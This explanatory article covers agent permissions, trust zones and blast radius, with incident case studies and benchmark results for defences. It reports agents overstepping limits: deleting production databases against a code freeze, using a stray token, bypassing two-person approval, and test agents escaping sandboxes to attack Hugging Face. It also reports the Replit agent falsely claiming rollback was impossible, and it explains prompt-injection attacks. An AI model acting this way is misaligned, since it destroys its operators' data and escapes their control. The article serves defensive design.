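# How narrow permissions and separate trust zones limit the damage from faulty AI agent integrations

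## Agent integrations, permissions and trust zones

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose which tools to use and respond to what they return. The tools are ordinary software functions that perform tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, changing code in a repository or starting a server in a cloud account. Separate software, called the harness, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model. An integration consists of the tools, credentials, data and settings that connect an agent to other systems. A credential is a secret, such as a token, key or password, that proves the right to use a system.

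Developers build many agent integrations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on other systems. The count covers only tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

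Companies limit the damage from a faulty integration in two main ways. Capability scoping restricts which actions an agent may take, on which resources, with which arguments and for how long. Trust zones divide a system into parts, each made up of components with the same level of trust, with checks on the links between parts.

### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with access to a mailbox, an order database and a payment service. An employee types "refund order 4417 if the parcel has come back". The harness sends this request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model calls a tool to retrieve the order record. After processing the record, it outputs a structured call to the `refund` tool with two arguments, the order number and an amount of 38 euros.

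The call is only text, so no money has moved yet. The harness parses it, attaches the shop's token for the payment service and sends the request. The payment service checks that the token is valid and covers refunds, then pays the customer and returns a confirmation. The harness adds that confirmation to the text the model reads next.

Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes" a call, and they leave the decision to the rest of the system. They find at least six places where a check can block the call. A guard beside the model can check the tool's name and arguments with little overhead, but it misses calls that other programs make to the tool by another route. A guard in the harness can also use the task and the earlier steps, though it works only within one framework. A wrapper around a single tool can cap the refund amount but cannot detect side effects inside the tool. A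 gateway in front of the tool server can check the token and the resource, often without information about the task. A sandbox, which restricts the files, network and processes a program can reach, stops a destructive shell command but cannot tell a proper email from an improper one. The target service makes the final check on the operation, often with no information beyond who holds the credential.

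Checks near the model have more context but less power to enforce than checks near the resource. A payment service, for example, can refuse a refund of 38,000 euros if the agent's token sets a lower limit, but it has no record of whether the parcel came back. The harness can look that up, but it can't stop a script on the same machine that reads the token from disk and calls the payment service directly. Some designs prevent this by keeping the credential with an intermediary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, MiniScope, which forwards an agent's requests without ever showing the agent a reusable credential.

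### Mistakes, wrong setups and attackers

The refund can go wrong because the agent errs, because people set it up badly, or because an attacker supplies the instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their operators, makes a similar distinction. The agent might misread the order, or state that a parcel has arrived when no record shows it. The people setting it up might give it a token that can refund any order of any size, or connect a test agent to the live database. An attacker usually uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the model follows them. For example, a customer's email might contain a line that tells the agent to refund forty orders to a new account.

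*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 incidents by cause and evidence. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated but only 2 of the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker. Some agents in the collection broke an explicit rule from their user, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a production database during a code freeze in 2025. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

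These are counts of reports, and an injection that quietly copies a mailbox may never be reported, so 2 in 72 is weak evidence that attackers are rare. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their catalog of 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Harm had occurred in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system's agent acted, but they say this share reflects how the records were collected, not the risk of deploying an agent. Even so, a company that only filters hostile text does not address most of the recorded real-world harm.

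Permission limits work regardless of what causes a fault. A token that cannot refund more than 100 euros at a time caps each wrong refund at that amount, whether it results from a misreading, a careless configuration or a forged instruction. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness built on this reasoning. It treats the model as unreliable rather than malicious, since hostile text may steer it and it may also misunderstand a policy on its own.

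### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Narrow permissions apply the principle of least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a right is misused.

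Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that summarizes an email and so needs no tool for sending, forwarding or deleting one. If it has those tools when it reads a hostile message, the only defence is that the model may refuse to misuse them. Removing unneeded tools doesn't prevent every error, because an agent that does need `refund` can still call it with a wrong amount. Surapani and colleagues therefore apply the principle to the list of tools, the arguments of each call, the data that comes back and whatever the agent passes to a sub-agent.

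Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with two rules about checking. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed. This second rule makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone blocked by an omission from the allowed list will soon complain, while an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed for years.

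Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. For example, a support agent with no permission to read the payroll database still has the authority to read it if it can message a finance bot that reads payroll and answers questions. An agent's authority covers everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it finds and other programs it can call.

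Much of an agent's authority is not granted for its task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone it recognizes. A program on an ordinary computer gets such authority from the account it runs under. A coding agent that a developer starts on a laptop to fix a typo can therefore also push code, read private files and delete cloud servers, if the developer can.

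Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic accident with ambient authority. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost. The compiler had authority from both the user and its licence, but its code had no way to specify which applied to a given write. A deputy is a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy is one that somebody has led into misusing that authority.

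Surapani and colleagues trace the same path through an agent. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the task's read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service has identified its caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

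Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of these designs, dates the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described an operating system built around it. Each process in their design has a list of capabilities, and each entry points to an object and states the allowed uses, such as reading or writing. A process that starts a subordinate process gives it an empty list and can copy into that list only capabilities it holds itself. In such a system, the Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for writing to it to give.

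For the invoice agent, the harness would pass a reference that only allows reading this week's invoice messages. The sub-agent could not pay anyone, whatever the email said. Surapani and colleagues argue that strictly applying this discipline removes the confused deputy, but they found no agent framework that enforces it from end to end, and they note that a capability for a whole email service is still far too broad. The compiler's programmers could attach the right capability to each write because they knew which was for debugging and which was for statistics, but in an agent, the model makes that choice after reading the hostile text. If a task needs both an inbox and a payment capability, the model can still pay when it shouldn't.

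### What a boundary check does

A trust zone is a part of a system whose components share one level of trust and whose connections to other parts pass through a check. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who compares something the visitor holds with something the guard knows. A boundary check for an agent has to make the same kind of comparison and also inspect the content that passes through, since ordinary text can contain instructions.

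NCC Group, a security firm that tests AI applications, describes an online shop that splits the work between two model instances. One can place orders but never sees product reviews, while the other reads the reviews but has no sensitive functions. If the reading model needs to suggest how many items to buy, ordinary backend code accepts only an integer or one item from a fixed list. A malicious review can then cause a wrong number, which the customer can correct before paying. NCC Group says fixed code must make this check, because a second model inspecting the text could be manipulated by it too. The drawback is that the reading model mostly cannot pass on free prose, which language models handle best.

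### Blast radius

The blast radius of an agent is all the data and systems that a fault or a takeover of the agent could affect. To find it, start from the set of actions that the agent's tools and credentials permit, and call it *A*₀. Add whatever any credential reachable through those actions permits, and repeat:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cup P(K(A_n))$$

Here *K*(*A*ₙ) stands for the credentials that the actions in *A*ₙ can reach, and *P* for the actions those credentials permit. A credential is reachable if the agent can read it or can get another program to use it. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new, which must happen because the set only grows and the number of credentials is finite. The blast radius is everything that the actions in the final set can touch.

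Suppose a coding agent may read and write one project folder and run tests. The folder contains a cloud token in a settings file named `.env`, where *MalTool* (2026) notes that developers commonly keep credentials. Round one adds what the token permits to the agent's permissions, including starting deployment jobs. The deployment job runs with the production database password, so round two adds reading and deleting customer records. If the database holds no further credentials, round three adds nothing.

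Saltzer and Schroeder posed an early form of this problem when they asked whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. A count from permissions alone errs on the side of caution, giving, in the words of Miller and Shapiro, a reliable "no" or "maybe". For example, if the deployment job runs only code that a second person has approved, the true radius is smaller than the count, provided the cloud token cannot be used to switch off the approval step.

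*Bounded Agents* (2026) also uses a budget to limit an agent's radius. Every resource has a weight between 0 and 1, and every agent has a budget ceiling. An agent's radius contains only the resources within its granted scope whose weight fits its unspent budget. The paper proves that a sub-agent's radius never exceeds its parent's, because scope and remaining budget can only shrink when one agent delegates to another. The proof covers only scope that the system has granted, which excludes access through a password left in a readable file, so an operator still has to search for such passwords before relying on the bound.

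### A sum for comparing limits

Two agents with the same blast radius can pose very different risks. The following formula is an aid to thought and not an empirical result:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{a} p_a \times L_a \times u_a$$

The sum is over the harmful actions *a* that the agent is able to take. For each action, *p* is the probability that the agent takes it in a given year because of any kind of fault, *L* is the loss if nothing is recovered, and *u* is the share of that loss that cannot be recovered.

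Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database worth 500,000 euros, and backups can restore 90% of the value. This adds 500 euros to the expected loss. A 0.2% chance of leaking the same data, at a loss of 300,000 euros, adds 600 euros, because backups can't undo a leak and *u* stays at 1. Better backups would reduce the 500 euros and revoking the agent's permission to delete would eliminate it, but neither would change the 600 euros.

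| Limit | Term it changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools, narrower credentials | The set of actions | No tool for changing a customer's bank details |
| Sandbox or zone boundary | The set of actions | No network route to the payroll system |
| Separating outside text from powerful tools | *p*, for injected instructions | The model that reads emails cannot call `refund` |
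| Human approval | *p* | A clerk confirms refunds above 100 euros |
| Short-lived credentials | *p*, for leaked tokens | A token expires after 15 minutes |
| Ceilings on arguments and volume | *L* | At most 20 refunds a day |
| Containment: stopping a fault from spreading or continuing | *L* | Staff revoke the token after several odd refunds |
| Backups and compensation | *u* | Staff restore the order table or reclaim a payment |

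Compensation, in the last row, means an action that offsets an effect already committed in an outside system.

The probabilities are the least reliable part of the sum. Nobody has good figures for them, one injected instruction can trigger several actions at once, and an attacker who finds one action blocked will try another. Removing an action requires no estimate of *p*, which is a practical reason to start there. But the sum counts only losses, so it leaves out the extra work for staff when, for example, a support agent cannot issue refunds.

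## How faulty integrations have destroyed and exposed data

Published incident accounts show which harmful actions agents have taken and what access they had. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database during ordinary development work, with no attacker involved. The people affected wrote their own accounts, which are more detailed than most news stories and sometimes contradict them.

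### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the software business, spent nine days building an app for its members on Replit, where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

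Replit's agent could write to SaaStr's live database throughout the code freeze. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and real users, but SaaStr's team had assumed there were two. After some of its queries returned nothing during the freeze, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, cite posts by Lemkin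 and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and credit the recovery to the platform's rollback.

Storing live records in the development environment exposed them but probably also made them recoverable, because the rollback covered that environment. Within 72 hours, Masad announced separate development and production databases, with the agent restricted to development by default. According to Replit's current documentation, a checkpoint rollback never changes the production database, which now has its own restore function. SaaStr welcomed the separation but noted that it still did not enforce a code freeze.

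### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help move a second project's website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate. He said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the platform's development and production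 versions also shared one state file. He also ran the agent in a mode that let it act without asking for permission.

The trouble began at about ten in the evening on 26 February, because Grigorev had a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and started to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six Grigorev expected. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive over the current state file, so Terraform's list of resources now included the live platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the command run.

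The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS had backed it up every night, but deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots.

He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff found a snapshot that his console did not show, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

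Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. The agent used only access that he had given it, and he was watching when it ran the destructive command. A request for confirmation might not have helped, because he believed that the state file listed only duplicates. Human approval makes a harmful action less likely only if the person can see what the action will affect, for example from a list of the resources it will delete.

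### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, his coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

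The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway's web dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent called an older interface that deleted the volume immediately.

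Accounts differ on how the agent got this credential. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that someone had given it the access for its work. Crane describes a token that the agent found, and so does Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The difference matters for prevention because shortening the agent's list of tools would have left the token on the disk, where any agent able to read files and send web requests could still use it. The blast radius calculation should count the token among the credentials that the agent's first set of actions can reach.

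Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's token. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project or environment already existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. On either account, someone who wanted a token to manage domains got one that could also delete databases, without any clear warning.

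Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted those too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway restored the missing data from "disaster backups" that it keeps at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane first alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still writing that Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire,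 deletes company's entire database*, quotes both men as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

### Why the data came back

Kaya and colleagues note that instructions did not stop the agent in any of the three cases and that a layer it could not reach saved the data. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had told the agent to leave production alone, and Crane's project had a written rule against destructive commands. These instructions were only text for the model to read and did not change what its credentials permitted. In each case, those credentials let the agent reach live data while working in development or staging.

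At AWS and Railway, the backup closest to the data was lost along with it. The provider controlled the copies that survived the delete requests. Replit's platform also kept checkpoints that survived the agent's database commands.

Neither Grigorev nor Crane had known about the copy from which their data was recovered. Grigorev had begun planning how to finish the current course without its records. Three recoveries are also too few to show that deleted data can usually be recovered, especially because a company that lost everything might have less reason to publish a detailed account. Anyone estimating the loss from a deletion should count only backups they have restored themselves.

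### Exposed data

Agents have also exposed data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* presents ROGUE-AI, a framework that rebuilds reported incidents to test their causes. Its catalogue includes cases in which coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. An OpenAI agent got into Australian health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government began investigating in September 2026.

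A larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes to test their hacking skills. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recounts that some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could reach agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials. Replacing leaked credentials does not undo the exposure of the datasets.

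### Harm with and without an attacker

The ROGUE-AI catalogue started from 253 reports of incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. The team compared each report with the most detailed source available and accepted 244 as verified. It then kept the 199 incidents that others could reproduce without training a model and in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm. Of these, 72 caused real-world harm and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on the market. The remaining 38 came from AI companies' own evaluations or from reports on attack campaigns.

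The most common cause of the 72 incidents, 62 of which had no attacker, was a wrong target (23), meaning the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount, as at DataTalks.Club. The second most common was unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower rights. Agents exceeded the scope of their task in 10 incidents and broke an explicit instruction in 7. In one incident, a user had told an email assistant to suggest deletions without carrying them out. That instruction disappeared when the assistant condensed its conversation history, and it went on to delete over 200 emails.

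Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each. Incidents without an attacker can also take services down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent called Kiro that was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people approve production changes, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

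Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 incidents that researchers demonstrated. Of those 76, 44 leaked data and 27 made unauthorized changes to systems. Because of these demonstrations, hostile instructions are the most common cause across all 199 incidents, at 82, but they caused few of the 72 that did real-world harm.

The Agent Incident Registry, the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, labels each event "realised" if a real party suffered a consequence and "demonstrated" otherwise. The Replit deletion is listed as realised. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, is listed as demonstrated because no source documents a harmed customer, although the paper describing it calls it a real-world exploit. The registry contains 487 records of events from 2022 to 2026, merged from 602 candidates and sorted by how the events became public.

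| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, but these include only 5 of the 184 realised harms. Combining them with the other records would make security research look like damage.

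Attackers account for a much larger share of real harm in the registry than in ROGUE-AI. The registry has 81 records of realised harm involving generative systems in which the agent itself acted. Of these, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 were failures without an adversary. Part of the difference arises because the registry starts three years earlier and ROGUE-AI puts ten attack campaigns in a separate group. The 44 attacks also include every type, and the count does not separate out those caused by injected text. Still, the claim that most real harm involves no attacker depends on how ROGUE-AI selects incidents, since only about two fifths of the harm in the registry had none.

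Even that share is large enough to matter for testing. InjecAgent is a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Kumar and colleagues found that every case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong database.

### What the catalogues miss

These collections cover only what people publish. The largest source in the registry is a single security researcher's website. Removing it raises the share of realised harm among generative agents' own actions from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

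Catalogues of AI incidents also overlap only partly. Wang and colleagues combined two public repositories and checked the entries with "agent" in the title. One repository had 20 such entries and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. They also sampled 280 records that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in their study.

For anyone choosing permissions, the most serious gap in the records is the lack of information about access and safeguards. The registry has a field for the access that an agent's tools had, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Wang and colleagues likewise found that incident reports rarely include what an agent was allowed to do or which actions needed approval. The catalogues document cases where agents deleted the wrong things, but they cannot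 show how many of those deletions a narrower credential would have prevented.

Two language models from different companies labelled each incident in ROGUE-AI, and a third settled the 134 on which they disagreed. A human author then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the labels for attacker and cause in all of them. The third model also relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them, but on the cause in only 55. The finding about attackers is fairly robust, since 56 incidents without one would remain even if all six disagreements were errors in the same direction. The order of the two leading causes is less certain, because they are only two incidents apart, at 23 and 21, and the labels for cause differed in 17.

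Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because each incident is assigned only one cause and many have several. The PocketOS agent acted on the wrong target, because it mistook the volume for a staging volume. It also held unchecked authority, because a token for web domains could delete a database. The catalogue's rule is to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which tends to draw attention away from the human choices behind the setup.

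An agent's own explanation does not settle the matter either. Crane published his agent's list of the rules it had broken, and many reports repeated it as a confession. But a model generated that list after the event, in answer to a question. Such text can be very wrong, as the Replit agent's statement about rollback was. The ROGUE-AI team therefore excluded agents' accounts of their own actions from its evidence.

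News reports and automated summaries add further errors. Of ROGUE-AI's 253 reports, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry labelled "AI generated" and dated 27 April, reports the loss of all backups and significant data loss, although Crane had announced the recovery on 26 April.

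Two of the 253 reports contradicted their best sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. The ROGUE-AI team caught the discrepancy because it looked for the most detailed source behind each story, and only 29 of its 199 eligible incidents rest on news reports alone. A catalogue built from headlines would have attributed the deletion to an agent and counted it as a reason to restrict agents' permissions, even though such restrictions would not have prevented the loss.

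## Limiting the actions an agent can call

Written instructions failed to limit what agents did at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. A tool-level rule enforces such limits in ordinary code, which compares each call the model proposes with a set of permitted calls, then either runs it or returns an error. The code checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent like the one at PocketOS could still get around a rule about named tools.

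### Five levels of restriction

The support agent that refunds order 4417 needs limits at all five levels that Surapani and colleagues distinguish: visible tools, the current step, arguments, returned output and sub-agents.

A customer service agent needs tools to look up an order, issue a refund and reply to the customer. It doesn't need a tool that changes bank details, so the harness leaves that tool off the list it sends to the model. The harness must also refuse calls to that tool, because a model can output the name of a tool that is not on its list.

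The harness can also withhold `refund` until the agent has looked up the order. The agent then cannot pay anyone when it first reads an instruction hidden in the customer's email, but the instruction stays in the model's context and the agent may follow it later.

Without limits on arguments, an agent that needs to refund 38 euros on one order can refund any amount on any order. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found this gap in their default settings. The frameworks restrict which tools an agent has, but they do not authorize each call. The paper's control, ScopeGate, checks every call and refuses by default.

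Limiting what a tool returns to the model protects data. An order record may hold a home address, a phone number and part of a card number, but a refund decision requires only the items, the price and the carrier's scan. If the harness removes the other fields before the model sees the record, the model cannot leak them.

A sub-agent should receive only what its subtask requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that sets a ceiling on rights for the whole task before the model reads any repository text or tool output. An agent that delegates must state the sub-agent's role, subtask and rights, and those rights must fall within the ceiling. Hostile text that the agent reads later can influence what it delegates but cannot raise the ceiling.

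### A rule for refunds

In plain pseudocode, the shop's rule could look like this:

```
allow get_order(order_id)
    if order_id == task.order_id
    return only items, total, refunded, carrier_scan

allow refund(order_id, amount)
    if order_id == task.order_id
    and order.carrier_scan == "returned"
    and 0 < amount <= order.total - order.refunded
    and amount <= 100
    and refunds_today < 20

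allow reply(text)
    send only to task.customer

sub-agents get get_order only
refuse everything else
```

The harness takes `task` from the form an employee used to open the case and looks up `order` in the shop's database. Neither value comes from the model. If the model could supply the order number that the rule compares against, the check would be useless.

Suppose order 4417 contains a lamp for 38 euros and a chair for 60. The customer sends back only the lamp, and the agent calls `refund(4417, 38)`. The harness runs the call because the order number matches the task, the carrier has scanned the parcel as returned, the amount is below both the 98 euros paid and the limit of 100, and the shop has issued only six refunds that day.

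The customer's email also contains a hidden line asking for a refund on order 4502. If the model follows it and calls `refund(4502, 45)`, the call fails the first condition. The harness returns an error with the reason, and the agent can carry on with the reply.

Suppose the customer falsely writes that both items are in the parcel, and the model therefore calls `refund(4417, 98)`. The call meets every condition, so the refund goes through and the shop loses 60 euros. The model could also make this call by misreading the record. A rule can check only facts that are recorded in some system, so to prevent this loss, the warehouse would have to record which items arrived. The rule could then cap the refund at their price.

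The fixed limits still cap the damage. An agent limited to twenty refunds a day of at most 100 euros each can pay out no more than 2,000 euros a day, provided all copies of the agent share one counter. Two copies with separate counters could pay out 4,000 euros.

### Who writes the rule

The shop can write its refund rule once because its cases are alike. A general assistant gets a different request every time, and nobody will write a new rule by hand for each one. Three research systems generate the rules automatically.

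*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) uses a language model to write rules for an agent's tool calls and a solver to check every later change to them. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It then writes rules that allow or forbid calls with certain arguments, for example allowing `refund` only for order 4417. Ordinary code checks each call against these rules, applying the forbidding rules first and blocking any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message that explains the refusal and tells it to try other tools or arguments.

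An agent often learns during a task that it needs other rights than it started with. After each call, a language model decides whether the rules might need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If they might, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the rules *P* allow. Progent applies new rules *P*′ automatically only if they allow nothing new:

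$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests this for every possible argument. Once the order record has arrived, a new rule capping the refund at 98 euros would pass. A rule that adds order 4502 would count as an expansion and take effect only with approval. A person can make that decision, or a setting can accept or deny all expansions.

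*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimizer, rather than a language model, to choose an agent's permissions. These permissions are scopes in OAuth, a protocol that lets a program use someone's account at a service such as Gmail without their password. Each scope covers certain methods, and MiniScope treats a scope that covers more methods as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and the optimizer finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in it. The user approves any new scopes, much as a phone user lets an app use the camera, and MiniScope checks each call against what the user has granted.

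MiniScope can restrict an agent only as finely as the service's scopes allow. If the payment service had one scope for all refunds, MiniScope would stop the support agent from changing bank details but would let it refund order 4502. The untrusted model also writes the plan, so a manipulated model can request a scope that the task does not need, and the user has to notice.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can call at each step. Before deployment, the system reads the agent's source code to list its tools, triggers each tool with a test prompt and writes a new description based on what the tool did. It labels tools that make lasting changes as high risk and tools that only read as low risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named. If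 it proposes both, the system postpones the high-risk calls.

A second language model judges each high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, which an injected instruction may have changed. But the summary draws on tool outputs, so hostile text can still reach the second model indirectly. Progent and MiniScope use no language model in their final checks.

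### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Two of the systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, and some tool results contain planted text meant to divert them. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions of those tasks with an attack added.

With GPT-4o as both agent and rule writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. This test approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Without updates to the initial rules, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and when a person reviewed every rule and expansion, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that told the rule writer to permit more tools, which raised the success rate only slightly.

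The same test shows the value of checking arguments. One rival defence used a language model to pick the tools for the task and removed the rest. It could only allow a tool completely or block it, and it stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks than Progent did.

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that need no extra rights. The 98-euro refund also requires no extra rights.

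*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assessed Progent before the May revision and warned that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver check now detects any relaxation, but an approver still has to judge whether the task needs it.

AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate of the defences that Betser and colleagues compared. Its agent completed more AgentDojo tasks than the unprotected agent, but took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. Removing AgenTRIM's judge or progress summary let more attacks through. Betser and colleagues report that agents completed clearly fewer tasks with Progent, but Shi and colleagues do not find this. Betser and colleagues took the rival systems' figures from the original papers, before Progent's revision, so their comparison does not show which system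 works better.

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to generate requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and tested how closely the permissions matched what the requests needed. They did not measure attacks. Commercial language models picked the smallest set of permissions in 70 to 83% of cases, and open models in 20 to 34%. MiniScope's optimizer always finds this set by design, and it added at most 7% to the running time. MiniScope also identified six real connectors that held more permissions than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18 to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user, which is often enough for some people to stop reading the prompts.

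None of these results measures protection against ordinary mistakes, such as acting on the wrong target, because every attack in AgentDojo is an injected instruction. A rule that limits the agent to the right order or database would stop many such mistakes, but the drop from 39.9% to 1.0% does not show how many.

### Fixed roles or a new rule for each task

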